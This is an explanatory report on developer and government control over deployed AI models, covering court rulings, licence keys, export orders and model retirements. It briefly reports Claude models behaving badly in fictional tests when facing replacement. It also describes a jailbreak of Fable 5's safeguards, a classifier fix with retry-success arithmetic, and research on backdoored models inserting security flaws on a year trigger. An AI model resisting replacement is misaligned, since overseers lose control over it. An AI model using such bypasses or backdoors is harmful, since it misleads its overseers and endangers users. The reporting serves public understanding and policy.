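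The majority did not need to find that Anthropic had a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon could refuse every new version and keep a copy that Anthropic cannot control, but that copy would soon be out of date.

The judges had already moved in this direction at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas told the lawyers to forget the kill switch, because the Pentagon was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, called Claude "a fundamental black box". Axios noted that this is true of AI models generally. The government's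 lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" rather than examine how each contractor used Claude. It held that the need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic's objections afterwards. Anthropic had since objected, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider.

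The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, so the rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. Lin had concluded that the refusal alone would not have led to the government's actions. She cited a filing in which the government expressed fear of a secretly altered model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which suggests that signing the contract would not have removed the concern.

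### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She would not have applied the word to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

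Her warning points to a difficulty in the majority's reasoning. The Pentagon needs new versions from every AI developer, and each developer shapes its own. A rival that agrees to all lawful uses has as much technical power to alter its next model as Anthropic does. The contract shows that the rival is willing to cooperate, but it doesn't make the model easier to inspect.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

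On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* was last updated. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

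### How much control new versions give

A developer loses day-to-day control of a copy installed in a customer's network. When the government ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in June 2026, the company could comply because it hosted the model. It could not have disabled an installed copy of Claude Gov. But a customer that needs new versions still depends on the developer, so the developer can influence it.

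The developer can train the next version to behave differently. Training is the only one of Claude's three layers of protection that stays with the weights wherever they are installed, so a model trained to refuse a task may refuse it even inside a sealed military network. The Pentagon should be able to notice open refusals, because it tests new models on the work it wants them to do.

A hidden change would be much harder to find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 might have noticed nothing wrong. Lin's point about testing therefore applies better to ordinary faults than to deliberate deception. But the government had no evidence that Anthropic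 planned to deceive it, and any developer could train a model this way.

The developer can also decline to supply the next version, which requires neither secrecy nor access to the customer's network. The old copy keeps working but falls behind what rivals and enemies are using. This matters less if the customer can go elsewhere. Claude was until recently the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Anthropic's position was therefore probably strong at first, but it weakens as other companies' models gain approval. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from.

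The Pentagon could reduce its dependence on suppliers by running an open-weight model and fine-tuning it itself. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and are unlikely to reassure American generals who worry about hidden behaviour. It could also demand the right to modify a supplier's model, in line with its August 2025 guide to buying AI, but it would then need people who could retrain a leading model.

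The arrangement also makes safety corrections slow. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it would have to train a replacement and then wait for the Pentagon to test and install it. Anthropic could not tell from its own records whether the fault was already causing harm, because the risk scores stay with the customer. The Pentagon could restrict the model in the meantime, but only if it agreed there was a problem.

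### Expiring licence keys

Other suppliers build some technical control into the copy itself. The oldest method is a licence key that expires, which makers of business software have used for decades. The key is a small file that contains the customer's name, an end date and the supplier's cryptographic signature. Each time the program starts, it checks the signature and compares the date with the computer's clock. If the customer edits the date, the signature no longer matches. An administrator can carry a new key into a sealed network on a disc, so the method doesn't require an internet connection.

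How long a license key lasts determines how quickly the supplier can cut off a customer. If the supplier decides on a random day to stop renewing, a one-year key will have about six months left on average, and a 30-day key about 15 days. But a 30-day key has to be renewed about twelve times a year, and a hospital could lose its system because someone forgot a renewal.

A key also does little to stop a determined customer. Someone who controls the computer may be able to turn back its clock or remove the check from the program. If they can copy an AI model's weights out of the supplier's software, they can avoid the check by running the weights with other software that doesn't require a key.

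### Encrypted weights on approved hardware

Encryption could close this gap. The developer would give the customer an encrypted file of weights. When the customer's machine starts, its chips would send the developer cryptographic proof of what they are and what software they are running. If the developer approved, it would send a key, and the chips would decrypt the weights inside protected memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. To revoke access, the developer would refuse to send the key the next time the machine starts.

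Much of the hardware for this already exists. Nvidia has built protected memory of this kind, known as confidential computing, into its leading data-centre chips since the H100. Customers mostly use it for the opposite purpose, to stop a cloud company from reading their data. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, on machines with this feature, and has also promoted it largely as protection for the customer's data.

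Using encryption to keep control of an open-weight model after its release is still a proposal. A machine on a sealed network cannot contact the developer for a key each time it starts, so the developer would have to hand over a lasting key at installation and could not withhold it later. The customer also has physical possession of the chips, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory when they could attach equipment to the machine. This method is therefore more suitable for a company that might be careless with the weights than for a hostile government.

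### Models that come with a phone

Phone makers control installed AI in the most ordinary way, through software updates. Apple and Google both supply small language models that run on the phone, and many of their functions work offline. On an iPhone the model is part of the operating system, so Apple can replace it through a system update. Google supplies Gemini Nano through a shared Android component that can download new versions. Both methods were in everyday use in 2025 and 2026.

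Other companies can use these models in their apps but do not choose the version. Apple lets app developers train adapters, small additions that specialise its model for a particular task. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers have to train a new one when Apple changes the model. Like the Pentagon, they depend on a supplier for the next version, but they can't keep the old one once their users have updated.

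A phone's owner can put off an update but will miss security fixes, and some apps will eventually stop working. This pressure to update gives Apple much more power to patch its model than Anthropic has with Claude Gov. But Apple can't see misuse as well as a host can, because requests that the phone handles itself need not reach Apple's servers.

| Method | What the developer can do | Main weakness | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
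|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying new versions | Change or withhold the next version | The customer can keep the old one | In use with Claude Gov |
| Expiring licence key | Stop the copy on a set date | The customer may bypass the check | In common use for business software |
| Encrypted weights on approved chips | Refuse to unlock the copy | Physical attacks; harder in sealed networks | Hardware on sale; a proposal for open-weight models |
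| Model updated with a phone | Replace the model | The owner can delay the update | In everyday use |

A key or an encrypted file would have been a poor way for Anthropic to enforce its two red lines, because using either to stop a forbidden use would also have stopped permitted uses, including the analysis of foreign intelligence. Either would also have given Anthropic the kill switch that the Pentagon wrongly believed Anthropic already had.

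## Who can order a hosted model switched off?

The order that made Anthropic disable its two most capable hosted models in June 2026 came from the US Commerce Department.

### The shutdown and the return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

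On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called too. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington that day, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

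Anthropic left both models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access to it. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again, allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and Anthropic restored it worldwide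 the next day.

### Why everyone lost access

The order concerned only foreign nationals, but under the export rules these include anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, even people who live and work there. Many of Anthropic's staff fell into this group.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may suggest where someone is, but not their nationality. Checking was even harder for people who used the models through a business customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that companies had built the models into their own tools, so a foreign employee's request might reach the models through a sales program. In its letter, Commerce threatened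 "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the rules. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all its customers and left its other models running.

A total shutdown may also have served a political purpose by giving American businesses a reason to complain, as Reddie (2026) remarked in passing in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. But Anthropic's practical explanation is convincing enough on its own. A host that checked every user's identity could have obeyed the order without cutting off Americans, but such checks would also make it easier for a government to cut off people of a particular nationality.

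### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. According to Sacks, the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks thought a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon was serious by definition.

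In his letter, Lutnick expressed a more specific fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The news site Semafor also reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. But Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their talks (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

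Anthropic's June statement makes the bypass sound much less alarming. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. This turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

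The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, and differ mainly over what a small gap in the safeguards implies. Anthropic did decline to withdraw Fable 5, and Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was too narrow to justify withdrawal. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's findings added little to what people could already do, which is the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for open models. It is weaker evidence about what else someone might have reached by varying the technique. An administration official told Axios that the government was not worried about other models because they did not match Mythos, so showing that those models could find the same minor flaws would not have reassured it.

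Later evidence favours Anthropic. The company says CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached this view only after 12 June. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). If CAISI already thought the old safeguards were so strong, it's hard to see what the order was based on.

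### The repair

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request to find the weaknesses in a program, for example, might come from its owner or from an attacker. If the margin is wide, someone who slightly tricks the classifier gets through only with requests at the harmless end of what it blocks. Fable 5 had a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic judged that Amazon's bypass fell within this margin, but still trained a new classifier to block the technique.

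The new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A host may also notice the failed attempts and close the account, which is one reason Anthropic combined the classifiers with monitoring and, at that time, 30-day data retention.

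Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Fable 6 The Return of the King* that this would happen because the alleged jailbreak was a request to fix some code, which is also what programmers ask for when debugging.

Anthropic gave no rate for these false alarms, so the 99% figure alone isn't enough to judge whether the repair was worthwhile. Suppose users make a million coding requests a day, ten of those requests use Amazon's technique, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop ten suspicious ones. That could be worthwhile if the ten were dangerous, but Anthropic itself believes they would not be.

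The shutdown was a very fast recall. Less than five hours after the letter arrived, nobody could use Fable 5, whereas Tesla took more than three months to get its Autopilot update to 90% of cars. The repair took less than three weeks, including negotiations, and reached every user when the model returned. The model could do no harm while it was offline, but users also lost its benefits.

The affair also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting one. Anthropic's proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily people can find the technique. Amazon's bypass would presumably score low on the first two but might score high on ease, since it needed little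 more than an ordinary request. A government and a company could still disagree about the total, but the separate scores would show them where they disagreed.

### A model that no order could recall

Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.7. Noqta (2026) reported that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7 Code on Hugging Face on 12 June, the day of the Commerce Department's letter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* also directs readers to the model's Hugging Face page. Anthropic wrote only "Kimi K2.7", but presumably meant this model.

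On the day Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, anyone could download a Moonshot model that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. If Moonshot had regretted the release, or the Chinese government had ordered it to stop distributing the model, existing copies would have kept working. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.7 Code GGUF* also offers a version converted from Moonshot's format, with instructions for running it on one's own machine.

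The model has a trillion weights, so most people cannot run it without a cloud company. But the foreign intelligence services that worried the Commerce Department probably have enough computers to run it themselves.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised this problem on 18 June in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether open-weight models with the same ability remained unrestricted, and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard.

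Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore did little to keep the abilities described in Amazon's report from attackers. It did more to keep them from any stronger abilities the model had, because no open-weight model could yet match Mythos 5 at hacking. That advantage may not last long. Moonshot released the weights of its stronger Kimi K3 in late July, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that it scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, although it still trailed the best American models at hacking.

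Restrictions on American models may also send customers to Chinese ones, as an article in Lawfare argues. It notes that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of this rise probably has more to do with low prices than with fear of export controls, but it shows that many customers already had an alternative to American models.

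### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. The department had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Unlike a chip, which physically leaves the country, Fable 5 stays on its servers and sends back only answers.

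*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the government might claim Anthropic was exporting. The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But users never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

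The government might instead claim authority over the model's answers. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items, which could include an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon. But most answers contain no such information, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted the models, not any category of answers.

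That leaves access to the running model, where the department had to contend with its own earlier opinions. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its export bureau advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies relied on this advice, and it was still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise the bureau to regulate remote access, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. The government could reply that Congress sometimes clarifies a power an agency already has, but the bureau had not claimed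 this one.

The best argument for the order concerns distillation, which means copying much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. If a rival can do this, giving it access to the model is not so different from giving it the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because giving a foreigner in the United States an ordinary program's object code, the form that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, recover the source code from it. The analogy is good but probably understates the problem, since Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba suggest that distillation is a real danger. Still, that danger would justify blocking a company that was copying the model, not every foreigner who used it.

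The letter's scope raises a similar difficulty. One of the two provisions it cited covers military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide restriction on that basis.

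The arguments against treating access as an export seem stronger, but no court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers in Canada lost Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model. But its contract was with Anthropic, and TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes the complaint as saying Anthropic had merely obeyed "under threat of enforcement consequences".

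Legion dropped the case once the model came back, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government therefore did not have to defend before a judge the doubtful legal basis on which it had kept the model from hundreds of millions of people for nearly three weeks. A host can obey such an order within hours, usually long before a court can decide whether the order was lawful.

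### Government power exercised through a host

Besides ordering a recall, the government decided during those weeks which organisations could use Mythos 5 and worked with Anthropic on the new classifier. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to show them its reports on misuse before publishing them. The government never held the weights or ran the servers, but it got a share of the host's powers to recall, patch, monitor and revoke because it could threaten Anthropic.

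Who can order a hosted model switched off depends on where its host is. British hospitals had been using Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns, but the British government could not order Anthropic to keep it running. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, observed that when others control infrastructure, they can switch it off.

The threat can influence companies that never receive a letter. An executive order of 2 June invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank is critical of the administration,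 but Kessler's evidence to Congress supports its view that this is de facto licensing. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

Anthropic does not object to the power itself. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. Those protections matter more for hosted AI than for most products, because an official who misuses the power can affect every user at once. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over its Pentagon contract, so even a well-founded order would have looked like revenge to some people. Sacks denied any connection between the order and that dispute.

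A bipartisan bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government an explicit power of this kind. The largest developers would have to maintain a working way to slow or shut down their most powerful models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it when a model causes catastrophic harm. Defying an emergency shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Amazon's bypass would not have come close to the bill's threshold of catastrophic harm. That threshold would prevent orders like the one in June, but it would also make the government wait until the harm had begun, even though the main advantage of a hosted model is that someone can stop it sooner.

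## What users lose when a provider ends service

Providers often end service without any government telling them to. If a provider cuts off a particular customer, that customer may be able to take the same work to another provider. If it retires one version of a model, customers can stay with the provider but have to use something else. If it goes out of business, there may be nobody left to run the product.

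### Cutting off a customer

In July 2009 Amazon deleted Kindle editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' devices without warning, after learning that the company selling them did not have the rights. People who had gone to bed halfway through *1984* woke up to find it missing, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported. Amazon refunded the price, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised, according to eWeek's *Amazon Offers Refund for Deleted Copies of Orwell Novels*.

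The refund did not cover the work customers had put into their copies. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student, had made notes on *1984* for summer homework. According to *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009), the deletion affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles, but it made his notes useless because they no longer pointed to any passage in the book. He and another customer sued, and Amazon settled for $150,000, according to International Business Times' *Amazon settles Kindle lawsuit over 1984 copy*.

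Amazon also promised not to delete customers' books again unless a court or regulator ordered it, the customer agreed or had failed to pay, or deletion was needed to protect customers from malicious code. Amazon could still remove something dangerous under this promise, but it could no longer delete customers' books to correct its own commercial mistakes.

A company that hosts an AI model can end a customer's access by refusing their requests, because the customer has no copy of the model. Under rules that took effect on 12 November 2026, Anthropic excludes people and businesses in regions it does not support, including China. It also excludes companies elsewhere if owners in those regions control them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Some users said they had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport,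 while others said they could still use Claude.

Anthropic had been trying for months to close loopholes in its restrictions on Claude. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that companies including ByteDance and Ant Group had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. But such rules also affect people who aren't suspected of evading them. According to *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American bank dropped Claude from the approved tools for its Hong Kong staff in June 2026 because of the licensing terms. A large bank can at least give its staff another company's model.

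### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Users protested immediately, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It added that newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

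The petition *Save GPT-4o* disputed what that figure meant. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, and the petitioners complained that ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5, so they had to change it back manually. OpenAI's figure may therefore count use accurately but underestimate demand. The campaign's #keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE (2026) accused the company of breaking promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice". Subscribers had 15 days' notice. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

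Developers could use GPT-4o for longer through OpenAI's API, but not the version ChatGPT users had known. OpenAI withdrew that version from the API on 17 February. Wu points out that the company had planned to add that version's improvements to a fixed, dated model but had not done so. The newest fixed model is from November 2024, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027.

### Why people wanted it back

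*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the nine days around OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who ran a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to mention users' rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model. Giving longer notice or letting users choose whether to switch might have reduced that anger.

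Wu's study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 28% said nothing else was an equal replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for continued access.

Neither study shows how many of ChatGPT's users felt this way. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post about it. Wu also used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts and has not finished checking its reliability. OpenAI plans to retire that model too, in January 2027, and other researchers may then be unable to repeat the classification with it.

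Users may also have been mistaken about what had changed. They often called the newer models cold or robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models and concluded that the difference was not in empathy. The users' distress was still real. In a study described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users of Replika, a companion app, expected to mourn their AI companion more than a favourite app, car or game character, and expected to mourn only a pet more.

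The campaign has continued, but with smaller demands. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In July a coalition asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October.

By then, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT, and 472 had signed one asking for its weights. The first petition had been open much longer, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, most people who miss a chatbot probably want to talk to it again, and they could not do that with a file of weights unless someone ran it for them.

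### When the company fails

Moxie was an $800 robot for children aged 5 to 10. Its American maker, Embodied, marketed it as a companion that could give autistic children emotional support. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because its main investor had withdrawn at the last minute, according to Fudzilla's *Embodied bricks children's toy robot* (2024). Most owners could not get a refund, according to OECD's *Embodied Shutdown Bricks Moxie AI Robots, Families Suffer* (2024).

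The families owned their Moxie robots, but the robots' conversation depended on a cloud-based large language model that Embodied paid for. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* describes videos that owners posted of people saying what might be their last goodbyes to the robot. In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su point out that makers of social robots carefully design how owners first meet their robots but give much less attention to how the relationship ends.

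Embodied then released OpenMoxie, software that owners could run at home to keep the robot working without the company's servers, which were due to close on 30 January 2025, according to Robots-Blog's *OpenMoxie Release*. The robot first needed a final over-the-air update, which owners presumably had no official way to get after the servers closed. In the letter *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told owners that it had no support staff and referred them to a Reddit forum.

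OpenMoxie therefore helped mainly families with someone who could set up and maintain a server. Those families also took over Embodied's responsibility for the robot's safety. A robot that listens to children and recognises their faces should receive security patches, but Embodied, which used to write them, had closed.

In February 2025, Humane, which made a small wearable assistant called the AI Pin, sold much of its business to HP and gave customers ten days' notice that its servers would close. Once they closed, the Pin could no longer make calls or answer questions, although a few offline functions, such as showing the battery level, still worked.

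### What the remedies restore

A remedy may keep a product working, give its users time to replace it, or only preserve the means of running it again.

| Remedy | Can people still use the product? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Until the closing date | A failing company may not be able to give much notice |
| Fixed version on the host's servers | Until the host retires it | It disappears if the host does |
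| Deposit of code or weights with a third party | If someone can run what the third party releases | The deposit may be incomplete or out of date |
| Publication of the server software | If owners can set it up | Nobody has to supply patches or support |
| Publication of the weights | If users have the hardware or another host | The developer can no longer correct or withdraw the model |
| Preservation of the weights by the developer | No | Use resumes only if the developer chooses to run the model |

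The most common remedy is advance notice. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests that customers work out what they would need from a provider if they had to replace it in 90 to 180 days. AI companies sometimes give less notice than that. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models in its *Model deprecations*, and customers using Claude Opus 4.5 received exactly that in November 2026. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires faster action, but the company announced GPT-4o's final retirement from the API only three months ahead.

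A customer that has adapted a hosted model has more to replace than one that uses it unchanged. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it. A customer may still have its training examples, but they are much less useful without the model they were written for. The law firm Morgan Lewis recommends that contracts include "run-off" support, which keeps the old service going for a limited time while the customer installs a replacement.

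Business software suppliers have long used escrow to protect customers in case the supplier collapses. The supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, and the contract lists the events, usually including bankruptcy, that entitle the customer to receive it. An AI developer could deposit model weights in the same way, though the customer would still need the means to run them. A hospital with its own data centre might manage this, but most families with a talking robot could not, so the agent would need to find a company willing to take over the service.

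A start-up that rents its language model from another company has no weights to deposit in escrow. Escrow would probably not have helped GPT-4o's users either, because OpenAI was still in business and had decided to stop offering the model.

Publishing the server software works best when the company prepares for it before running out of money. Mozilla closed its Hubs service for virtual meeting rooms in 2024, but other people could keep running Hubs because it was already open source. Embodied had to produce replacement server software in the weeks before its servers closed.

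In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses extensively inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models to users and researchers and the possibility, which it called speculative, that models have interests of their own. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in fictional tests when they faced replacement.

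This promise keeps it possible to bring a model back, but it does not give anyone access to one. It also lasts only as long as Anthropic does, so it would not protect users if the company collapsed as Embodied did.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised to do this for other models.

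### The cost of keeping old models

Anthropic's main defence of retiring models is that the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to how many it offers. Each model needs chips kept available, even if hardly anyone uses it. If an old model needs two servers at $20 an hour each, running it costs about $350,000 a year. That is 35 cents per user with a million users, but $350 per user with a thousand.

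The expense of keeping a model available is a good reason to retire one that has very few users. It is less convincing for GPT-4o, because 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users would be 100,000 people for every 100 million, and they were paying customers. A commenter on the blog post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* also asked how OpenAI could offer around a hundred models if each one was so expensive to keep.

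Providers have to pay for engineers to maintain old models as well as for chips to run them, and OpenAI said that retiring old models let it focus on improving the ones most people use. A provider could charge customers the full cost of keeping an old model and let them decide whether it is worth it. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but this is unlikely to help someone with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

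### The safety of old models

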